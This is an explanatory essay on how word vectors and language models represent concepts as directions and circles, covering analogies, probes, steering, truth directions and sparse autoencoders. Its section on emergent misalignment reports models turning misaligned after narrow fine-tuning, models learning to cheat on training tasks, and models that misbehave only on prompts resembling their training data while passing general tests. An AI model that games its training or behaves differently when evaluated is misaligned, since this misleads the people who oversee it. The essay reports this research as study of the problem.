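This result suggests that the parallelogram doesn't come from how often king and queen occur together, which is evidence against the account by Ethayarajh and colleagues, whose condition depends on that frequency. It doesn't refute their theorem, because the theorem covers only vectors that reproduce every cell of the table, and real vectors smooth over single cells.

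Korchinski and colleagues call their model a great simplification. It does not account for ambiguous words such as "bank", which has different neighbours when it means a company than when it means the side of a river. It also treats attributes as a flat list, although some form hierarchies.

The model suggests why results on analogy tests are uneven, although this explanation isn't in the original paper. Going from "snake" to "snakes" changes only one attribute, and the same change works for thousands of nouns. Going from "car" to "engine" changes many attributes, and going from "tree" to "branch" changes a different set. On this account, parts and wholes have no consistent offset because no single attribute separates them.

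### The order in which the structure appears

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, studied how this structure develops during training. Two of the four researchers, Karkada and Bahri, also worked on the attribute model, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

They began with a problem for the PMI story. If word2vec factorises the PMI table, you should be able to skip the training and factorise the table directly. They tried this on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with 200 numbers per word, and tested the results on the Google analogies:

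| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Their approximation of word2vec, trained | 65.1% |
| The target of their approximation, factorised directly | 66.3% |
| PMI with negative values set to zero, factorised directly | 50.6% |
| PMI, factorised directly | 8.4% |

The 8.4% is a strong reason not to take the PMI result too literally. PMI goes to minus infinity as two words' co-occurrence count goes to zero, and most pairs of words rarely or never occur together. A least-squares fit is therefore determined mostly by pairs that don't matter. Korchinski and colleagues avoided this by adding 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, so no entry could fall below log 0.01, or about −4.6.

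Karkada and colleagues replaced word2vec's training objective with a simpler formula that closely matches it when the vectors are small. They then showed that the simplified program factorises a different table. If r is the ratio of how often two words occur together to how often they would by chance, the entry is

2(r − 1) / (r + 1)

When r is close to 1, this measure is almost the same as PMI. For r = 1.1, both are about 0.095. But this measure can't go below −2 or above 2. For king and crown in the invented count, where r is 40, it is 1.90, while PMI is 3.69.

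The four-word analogy is no longer exact with this table, because the table contains a little of the product of attributes. If you put the four ratios from the worked example into the formula and factorise the result, the unwanted third coordinate has a size of 0.341, compared with 0.632 for the raw ratio and zero for PMI. The sum is then slightly closer to queen, at a distance of 1.36, than to king, at 1.43. Word2vec therefore doesn't quite learn the table that gives an ideal parallelogram, but the table it does learn is close enough for the arithmetic to work.

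The simplified program is easy to analyse, so Karkada and colleagues could also work out the order in which it learns. If the vectors start out very small, the program learns the table's eigenvectors one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue. Each eigenvector's contribution barely grows at first, then rises quickly and levels off. An eigenvector with twice the eigenvalue takes roughly half as long to learn. Their derivation isn't fully rigorous, but its predictions matched the training runs well. Real word2vec followed much the same sequence, though the steps were somewhat less distinct.

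On Wikipedia, the first direction picked out names typical of biographies, such as Jones, Scott and Gary. The second picked out "government", "council" and "national", and the third "adjacent", "located" and "built". So the program learned broad topics first. The eleventh direction was about warfare, and by the hundredth the nearest words had no obvious theme.

Karkada and colleagues found that the typical offset behind an analogy is a mixture of a handful of the strong directions, plus a lot of noise, and doesn't match any one of these directions. For pairs such as "went" and "going", many of the strong directions related to history or change over time. That makes sense for vectors trained on an encyclopedia, which uses the past tense mostly to write about the past, but the same offset might combine different topics if the vectors were trained on recipes or text messages. This mixing also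 means that the attribute model is too tidy, since in its simplest version each attribute has its own direction.

They describe each offset as a shared part plus a random part that differs from pair to pair. This fits the modest agreement between offsets that Fournier and colleagues measured. If the random parts have nothing in common, an average cosine of 0.30 means the shared part makes up about 30% of an offset's squared length. As the program learns more directions, the shared part first stands out more clearly, then noise from the later directions begins to obscure it. Relations whose shared part stood out most at its peak also scored highest on analogies.

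Accuracy doesn't always fall when the noise dominates, because adding dimensions also moves words further apart. A noisy estimate of where "Tokyo" should be may still be closer to "Tokyo" than to any other word.

The approximation used by Karkada and colleagues makes each word's two vectors identical, the same assumption that Allen and colleagues criticised in earlier theories. It has to be harmless only for the strongest directions, and their scores suggest that it is. Karkada and colleagues didn't compare their results with GloVe or train at a modern scale.

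### A regularity in text

The second step in the argument from king and queen was that the arithmetic reflects regularities in text rather than a quirk of one algorithm. There is good evidence for this, since Karkada and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy as word2vec by factorising a table of counts, without a neural network. The best available explanation is that some attributes of a word affect which other words appear near it, and do so more or less independently of each other. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a related explanation for analogies inside language models.

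But this pattern in how people write could have more than one cause. Perhaps royalty and sex affect word use separately because they are separate features of people, and writers describe people accurately. That would be encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Or the cause may be mostly grammar. English requires "she" for both a queen and a woman, and that rule alone would make many of the ratios match. Grammatical rules apply in the same way to thousands of words, much as the attribute model assumes, so it makes sense that inflections have the most consistent offsets.

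Word counts alone don't show whether a parallelogram reflects the world or only how people write. "Wizard" and "witch" could form one with "man" and "woman" even though wizards and witches don't exist, as long as novelists wrote about them the way they write about other men and women.

The explanation also weakens one argument for convergence, which is that word2vec and GloVe produce the same structure despite seeming to be different methods. Both condense the same kind of table, so you'd expect both to capture its strongest patterns.

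## Do language models represent concepts as directions?

Word2vec gives an ambiguous word such as "bank" a single vector. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, also starts with one fixed vector for each token (a word or a piece of one). Each layer of the transformer then changes that vector based on the words that came before. After a few layers, "bank" has one vector in a sentence about rivers and a different one in a sentence about loans.

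Each layer changes the vector in two steps. First, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier words. Then a feed-forward network processes the result at each position separately. Both steps work by addition:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model has a vector λ(x) for the whole text so far, x. It also has an output vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary, and it turns the dot products into probabilities for the next word:

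P(y | x) = e^(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ e^(λ(x) · γ(y′))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Like word2vec, a large language model makes its final prediction with a dot product between a context vector and a word vector. But the language model's context is the entire preceding text, and nearly all of its computation is used to produce the context vector.

### Three meanings of "linear"

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that people use it to mean at least three things:

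- Offset: the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" points the same way as the difference between "woman" and "man", and so on for other such pairs.
- Reading: a linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, can tell you whether the text is in French or English.
- Changing: adding a fixed vector to the activations makes the model switch from English to French, and changes nothing else. Researchers call this steering.

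You can have one of these without the others. Suppose the French texts in a dataset are mostly about men. A probe for French may partly detect men, and it will still do well on that dataset. But steering with the probe's direction might change the gender of the people in the text along with the language.

The term "linear representation hypothesis" is still ambiguous. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists several uses of the term, including as a general justification for linear tools. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

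### How one definition connects them

Park and colleagues start from counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ in one concept only, such as king and queen, or king and the French "roi". A concept has a linear representation in the output vectors if the offset of every such pair is a positive multiple of one direction g:

γ(queen) − γ(king) = α g, with α > 0

Each pair can have its own α. This condition is weaker than requiring a parallelogram, because the offsets must be parallel but can differ in length.

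Reading follows almost immediately. If you divide the probability of "queen" by the probability of "king", the sum over the vocabulary cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x) · g

So if you know that the next word is one of the pair, you can use the dot product of the context with g to tell which is more likely. The same g works for man and woman.

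Changing a concept is harder, because a good steering vector must not change other concepts. It needs a positive dot product with the gender direction g and a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender. In an invented two-dimensional example, gender has the direction g = (1, 0) and language has the direction h = (1, 1). Adding g to the context favours "queen" over "king", since g · g = 1, but it also favours French over English, since g · h = 1. Adding (1, −1) instead favours "queen" without affecting the choice between French and English, since its dot product with g is 1 and its dot product with h is 0.

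The steering vector therefore equals the offset only if independent concepts are at right angles, and the model's predictions don't determine whether they are. If you stretched all the output vectors in some direction and shrank the context vectors to compensate, the angles between concepts would change but every probability would stay the same. This makes it hard to infer how concepts are related from ordinary cosines.

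Park and colleagues deal with this by changing how they measure angles. They look for a "causal inner product", a replacement for the dot product under which concepts that can vary independently come out at right angles. Their estimate is

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is a table of how the coordinates of the output vectors vary together across the vocabulary. The estimate assumes that if you pick a word at random from the dictionary, knowing whether it is French tells you almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under that assumption, multiplying the offset direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives the steering vector. One set of word pairs then yields an offset, a probe and a way to steer. The choice isn't unique, since a whole class of inner products meets the condition and they took the simplest.

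They tested this on the version of LLaMA-2, Meta's open model, that has 7 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). They used 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS, the broad analogy test. For each word pair, they averaged the offsets of all the other pairs for the same concept and checked whether the left-out pair's offset pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the left-out pairs matched the average direction much more closely than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, which word vectors also fail to capture.

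Steering also worked. After "Long live the", the model's top prediction was "king". As Park and colleagues added more of the gender vector, "queen" became the top prediction and "king" fell out of the top five. In a broader test, the gender vector raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king".

Part of this is true by construction. Because the final scores are dot products, adding a vector to λ(x) shifts the log-odds between *any* two words by a fixed amount, even unrelated words like "king" and "banana". The empirical finding is that the offsets of different pairs agree, so one vector works for all of them. The evidence that independent concepts are at right angles is weaker. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post, objects that this pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Random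 directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so finding that concept directions are too is weak evidence about meaning.

Word pairs also limit which concepts anyone can study this way. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no pair of words differs only in truthfulness, and that a single pair can differ in several concepts. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park et al. extended the definition to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". They estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in two newer model families, Gemma and LLaMA-3.

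### Additions inside the network

The 2023 definition covers only the final context vectors and the output vectors, but most of the computation happens in earlier layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied those earlier layers in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They applied the model's final word-scoring step to the vector at every layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

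When GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model, processed a prompt asking for the capital of Poland, the leading candidate for the answer in its later-middle layers was "Poland". At layer 19 it switched abruptly to "Warsaw", mostly because of what the feed-forward network added there. The same sequence, first the country and then its capital, appeared in models of up to 176 billion parameters.

Next they saved the vector that the network had added and put it into unrelated text, a meaningless loop of words ending in "China". The model would normally have continued with "China", but when the saved vector replaced the feed-forward outputs in layers 18 to 23, it produced "Beijing". This is very close to word-vector arithmetic, since adding the same vector leads from Poland to Warsaw and from China to Beijing.

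The capital vector put the right capital first in only 21.3% of cases, although it raised the right capital's typical rank from about tenth to third. For more than a third of countries, it had no real effect. The equivalent vectors succeeded 53.5% of the time for capitalising a word and 7.8% for putting a verb in the past tense. In the larger model GPT-J, the effects were strong for capitalising but smaller for the other two tasks. The mechanism appeared only in one-to-one relations, where each input has one answer and each answer has one input. Merullo and colleagues note that word vectors have the same limitation.

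Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a vector for a whole task rather than a single step. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, such as a list of words with their opposites. Todd and colleagues looked for the part of the network that carries the information about which task it is:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and record each attention head's average output.
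2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer reveal the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from the good prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Pick the heads with the largest effect across all tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task you want.

In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, they built the "function vector" from just 10 of the model's 448 attention heads. They added it about a third of the way through the network while the model processed a single word, with no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%, and reached 74.2% on 34 further tasks. These figures leave out questions that the model got wrong even with ten proper examples. According to *Which Attention Heads Matter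 for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Hendel and colleagues discovered such vectors at about the same time.

A function vector is a direction for a task, not an offset between words, so it can exist even when no single offset relates the words. The function vector for opposites works, for example, although no fixed step v could lead both from "big" to "small" and from "small" to "big". Taking that step twice would bring you back to where you started, so v would have to be zero. The function vector also stops working if you add it in the late layers, so it seems to set off later computation instead of carrying the answer itself.

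### How many relations are linear?

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how far a simple formula could stand in for the network. In the sentence "Miles Davis plays the", the early layers build up a vector s for Miles Davis that contains many facts about him. Later layers extract "trumpet". The researchers approximated all of the later computation for a relation by

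o ≈ W s + b

where s is the subject's vector and o is the final vector, from which the model picks its word. The matrix W can stretch and rotate vectors, and b is a fixed shift. To find W, they measured how small changes in s affect o, and averaged the results over eight examples. They also scaled W up by a constant, because it consistently underestimated the size of the change.

For 48% of the 47 relations tested, the formula gave the same answer as the full network for most subjects. A plain offset, which is the formula without W, did clearly worse. This fits the earlier results for word vectors, where general linear maps also beat a single offset.

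The formula worked poorly for other relations. GPT-J can name the heads of many companies, for example, but the formula reproduced few of its answers, so the network must be doing something less simple to get them. The test was fairly generous, because it included only facts that the model already had right and checked only the first token of each answer. About half of the relations still failed, so a network can evidently store a fact reliably without storing it in a linear form.

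### Truth

Offsets and relations mostly concern single words, but truth is a property of whole statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and recorded LLaMA-2's activations at the full stop. They then subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

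A direction found by training a probe on true and false statements might track likely text rather than true text, so "The Geometry of Truth" included negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is "France", which makes the statement false. For negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.89. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets like these, which is good evidence that the truth probes were detecting something other than likelihood.

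The truth probes also transferred between topics. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly labelled more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. In the 13-billion model, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions, but in the 70-billion model they shared one direction. This is what you'd expect if larger models form a more general concept of truth.

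Marks and Tegmark then added or subtracted the direction while the model judged whether statements about Spanish words were true. A score of 0 means that this had no effect. A score of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did real truths, or the reverse:

| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
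|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two methods for cities label statements about equally well, but in the smaller model one direction has far more effect than the other. So a direction that works well as a probe may not work well for steering. Successful steering also doesn't prove that you have found the concept you were looking for. The direction for likely text, in the last row, is a poor guide to truth, but it still changed many of the model's judgements, perhaps because the true statements in this test were nearly always the likely ones too.

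Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so their results can't distinguish a direction for truth from one for common belief. This is a large gap in the evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns abstractions that come from the structure of the world, because a direction for common belief would track what people think.

### Place and time

Places and dates are a better test of whether a model has picked up structure from the world, because the distance from Denver to Boston isn't set by convention. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed LLaMA-2 the names of almost 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They also trained probes to predict dates for historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines.

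In the 70-billion-parameter model, the linear probes had an R² (the share of the variation that their predictions account for) of 0.91 for the locations of places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.84 for the death dates of historical figures. More flexible, non-linear probes did hardly any better. For places in New York City, the R² was only 0.36.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. If the model had a separate feature for each country and no notion of location, a probe could learn from its training labels where each country is and add up the features to produce the map. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the training data. For each place, they measured the share of the probe's predictions for all places that landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did, so 0 is perfect and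 random guessing gives 0.5. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for countries left out of training. The probes tended to put these countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has learned location itself.

Another problem is that place names contain many clues to location. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a later re-test, compared the probes with predictions from spelling alone and attributed between half and two-thirds of the raw score for world and US places to spelling. If, for example, spelling alone scores 0.55 and the probe scores 0.88, the probe has recovered 0.33 of the remaining 0.45, or 73%. The actual figures were between 63% and 77%, so most of the original finding holds up. The New York result does not, because its scores are too low to show whether the models have a map of the city or only use clues in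 the names. Larger models score better, but that may only be because they make better use of those clues.

### Why next-word training favours directions

It isn't obvious why a network with dozens of layers would represent a concept as something as simple as a direction. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on the training task. They assume that text reflects a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts, some determined by the context and the rest by the next word. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, which is then determined by "king" or "queen".

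Their first argument concerns contexts that leave gender open. In any context, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are the dot product of the context vector λ(x) with the offset between the two words' vectors. If "woman" against "man" has the same log-odds as "queen" against "king" in every context that leaves gender open, the two offsets have the same dot product with each of those context vectors, so they agree in every direction the context vectors cover. The assumption of equal log-odds is the ratio condition for word vectors with whole contexts in place of neighbouring words, and it is just as unrealistic. A book about medieval France makes "king" much more likely than "queen" without doing the same to "man" and "woman".

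The second argument doesn't need matching odds. Some contexts settle the gender completely, so one word of the pair should have a probability of practically zero. The log-odds would then have to be infinite. Training can't reach infinity, so it goes on lengthening the offset. Call the vector for a context that settles on female w₁ and the vector for one that settles on male w₀. In Jiang and colleagues' simplified version of training, the offset Δ from the male word to the female word reduces

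e^(−Δ · w₁) + e^(Δ · w₀)

Each correction adds some of w₁ to Δ and subtracts some of w₀. These two vectors are the same for every pair, such as king and queen or man and woman. As the offsets grow, their random starting points matter less, and Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between any two offsets approaches 1.

The proof covers only part of the training process, because it holds the context vectors fixed while the output vectors are updated. It also assumes that each word reveals the value of every concept. But experiments on simulated data produced the predicted linear structure, and some of the theory's predictions also held in LLaMA-2.

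If the account is right, directions come from learning to predict words and don't depend on the details of the transformer, which helps explain why they appear in so many models. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis less than it may seem to, because the account takes the concepts as given. For example, the French word for "table" is feminine purely by convention, and the account would predict a direction for grammatical gender just as readily as for anything in nature.

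### A shared direction for misconduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues accidentally found a much broader concept than gender or location. They fine-tuned language models, which means training finished models further on a small dataset, to write computer code with security holes. The models then began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time and the newer GPT-4.1 about 50%.

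Other narrow datasets have the same effect. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. It also cites work in which models became misaligned after learning to cheat on their training tasks, and even after training with rewards that had no harmful content.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for what these models had in common. They fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and took the average difference between its activations for misaligned and aligned behaviour. According to the survey, adding this direction to the original chat model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned, and removing it from the fine-tuned model got rid of the misalignment. Versions fine-tuned on different datasets had nearly the same direction.

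The most likely explanation is that the chat model already had a general representation covering both bad medical advice and reckless financial advice, and that fine-tuning strengthened it. Training could instead have taught the model to give bad advice only about medicine. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that training produces the broad solution because it is easier to find. You would expect this if harmful conduct were a compact concept in the model, and it is the most encouraging result here for anyone who hopes that human values have a simple representation.

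But all of these versions started from the same chat model, so they could have inherited the direction from it. Their agreement shows that one network has one such direction, but not that a separately trained network would have it too. It is also unclear whether the direction stands for harm. It could stand for a type of character common in human writing, such as the villain or the careless adviser. The chat model had also been trained to be helpful and harmless, which may have created or sharpened the contrast.

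Later work suggests that a single direction for good and bad is too simple. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then steered the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector taken from the original. Its score on an honesty test rose from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, higher than before the fine-tuning. The honesty direction had therefore survived the fine-tuning. But at least 20.8% of the model's answers were still misaligned, so honesty and good conduct are partly separate in this model. *Knowingly Wrong* also cites models that misbehave only when a prompt resembles their fine-tuning data and look fine in general tests.

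The case also supports Wentworth's warning that a model can have a concept of human values without acting on it. If the chat model did have a general concept of harmful conduct, a small amount of bad data was enough to make the model misuse it.

### Do models use these directions?

The third step in the argument from king and queen is that current language models hold comparable directions and use them to produce their output. The evidence that these directions exist is strong for gender, language, truth and a fair number of relations. The evidence that models use them is good but less complete. Removing a vector shows that the model depended on it, but of the experiments above, only the work on misalignment clearly did this. Adding a vector shows only that later layers respond to it. Most of the detailed results also come from open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, several of them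 from 2023 or earlier, so applying the claim to the leading systems of 2026 takes some extrapolation.

With that reservation, the third step holds for many concepts, but not all. About half of the relations that Hernandez and colleagues tested don't fit a linear formula, and LLaMA-2, like word2vec, doesn't represent the relation between parts and wholes as a direction.

These directions are also limited evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis because, in nearly every case, researchers chose a human concept first, supplied the word pairs or labels, and then looked for a direction to match. This method can show that human concepts are represented somewhere in the network, but not that they are the main ones it uses or how much of its activity they leave unexplained.

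## How much do interpretable directions leave out?

A probe may find a property in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that property. The probe may even have learned most of the property from its own training labels and little of it from the activations.

Researchers check for this with control tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe picks out nouns from the activations with 97% accuracy. Researchers then give every word a random label, so that "cat" is always a 1 and "river" always a 0, and train the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are meaningless, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. If it scores 95% on them, its 97% accuracy on nouns is little evidence about the network. A score of 60% would suggest that the network itself probably does much to separate nouns from other words.

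A control task tests the probe, but it can't show whether the network uses the property the probe detects. Testing that requires changing the property inside the network and checking whether the output changes.

### A property you can read but not use

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, Gurnee and colleagues, for example, computed a vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. To find the one for "Spanish", they measured how small changes in the activations affected the model's tendency to say "Spanish", either immediately or later in the text, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. They could then use these vectors to measure how strongly "Spanish" was present in an activation, or to swap it for "French".

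They gave the model passages that never named their own language, and asked different questions about them. For a Spanish passage, the swap had these effects:

| Task | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
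| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it had a French sentence in it) | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" was about equally readable in every task, and the results were similar across eight passages. A probe would therefore have found the language in every task, but changing it made a difference only when the model had to name the language or reason about it.

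The model needs some information about the language to continue in Spanish, so it must have that information in another form. An intervention that has no effect shows only that the model doesn't rely on that particular vector for that particular task. Determining whether a model uses a concept at all is harder, because it can have several versions of the concept and use them for different things.

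### Circles and curves

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. If you put the months along a line, December and January end up at opposite ends. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and the small open model Mistral 7B arrange the months and the days of the week in circles.

A circle makes calendar arithmetic easy. If January is at 30 degrees, February at 60, and so on to December at 360, then November is at 330. Moving five months forward adds 150 degrees, which gives 480. Subtracting a full turn leaves 120, which is April. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles for sums like this. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the exact shape for weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts hedged between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves."

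A stranger exception comes from recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps everything in one vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to memorise a sequence and repeat it. The smallest ones, with 48 or 64 numbers in the vector, distinguished positions by size instead of direction. They used the same directions to store items at every position, and the position determined how much each item contributed to the vector. The researchers compared the result to the layers of an onion. Any direction cuts through several layers, so no direction isolates one position.

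Networks with 128 numbers or more did give each position its own set of directions, so layered storage may occur only in networks too small to do so. The task was also artificial. But Csordás and colleagues point out that researchers who test what a network uses typically intervene only on linear representations. If a large language model did store something in layers, most current methods would miss it.

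Curved representations also occur in a large commercial model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters it has written, although its input comes in tokens of different lengths. The researchers found that it represents this count as a position along a curve in a space of only a few dimensions. Different features respond to different stretches of the curve, much as "place cells" in an animal's brain respond to different places.

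The count of a line's length is another case where the readable concept isn't the one the model uses for the task. In the 2026 study of Claude, the model wrapped lines at about the right column while no number words were readable in its activations. Swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared in the activations, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

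### Why would text produce a circle?

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues trace these shapes to word counts. They start from the observation that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so March and April occur together about as often as September and October. They call this translation symmetry.

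An invented example with four seasons shows why this produces a circle. Suppose each season's name occurs near itself three times as often as chance predicts, near the neighbouring seasons exactly as often as chance, and near the opposite season a third as often. In the measure that word2vec approximately learns, 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), these ratios become 1, 0 and −1:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
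|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Two eigenvectors account for the whole table. One is (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts winter with summer, and the other is (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts spring with autumn. They have the same eigenvalue, so the two axes have the same scale. The coordinates are therefore winter (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0) and autumn (0, −1), which are four evenly spaced points on a circle.

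For the twelve months, the two strongest patterns are waves that complete one cycle a year, and together they form a circle. Weaker patterns complete two or more cycles a year and add ripples to the circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

They also prove that a linear probe can recover a date or location from such waves, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. So the successful probes for latitude and longitude in LLaMA-2 don't show whether places lie on a flat map or a curved sheet inside the network.

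Like the king and queen parallelogram, the circle of months doesn't depend on the words occurring together. The researchers took a table of co-occurrence counts for 25,000 words and deleted every entry for a pair of months. The vectors still put the months in a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which has other meanings). Other words, such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane", are more common near some months than others. A handful of very seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

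A circle for the time of year is compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about which quantities learners keep track of and doesn't require them to store each one as a direction. In the model that Karkada and colleagues use to explain the circle, seasonal words are independent of each other once you know the time of year, which is the mediation condition for a natural latent. Many words also give clues to the time of year, which is a loose form of redundancy. The researchers assume the independence rather than test it, but time of year, which is cyclical, is a plausible natural latent.

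A circular representation doesn't by itself show that a model has found a natural abstraction. Models arrange both the months and the days of the week in a circle, but the year is a cycle because the Earth goes round the Sun, whereas the seven-day week is a human convention.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

All the methods so far need someone to decide what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to list a network's concepts without that decision. They rest on the idea of superposition, which is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as only a few are active at a time.

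Three features can share two dimensions, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first is active, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero gives the right answer. If the first two are both active, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so you can still tell which two are active. But if all three are active at once, they sum to zero.

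A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It has a dictionary of directions that is many times larger than the number of dimensions, and rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

f = TopK(E(x − b)), x̂ = D f + b

The table E turns the activation into one score per dictionary entry. TopK keeps the k highest scores, perhaps 32, and sets the rest to zero. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, b is a fixed shift, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize |x − x̂|². Older versions set negative scores to zero and penalize the total size of the scores (an L1 penalty) instead of fixing how many to keep.

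If a network has one true list of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same text in the same order. Only the random starting values differed. They then paired the features across the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its column in D and its row in E had the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

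Only 42% of the features were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Larger dictionaries had a smaller share of features in common, though longer training increased it. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. So you can't tell whether another run would find a feature by how sensible it looks.

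The size of the dictionary also affects what counts as one feature. A feature in a small dictionary may split into several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. A specific feature can also take over part of a general one, which researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with L may fail to respond to "lion" because another feature already does. This matters for the claim that natural abstractions are discrete, since a set of features that keeps splitting as the dictionary grows doesn't look like a fixed set of concepts.

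### Features in networks that have learned nothing

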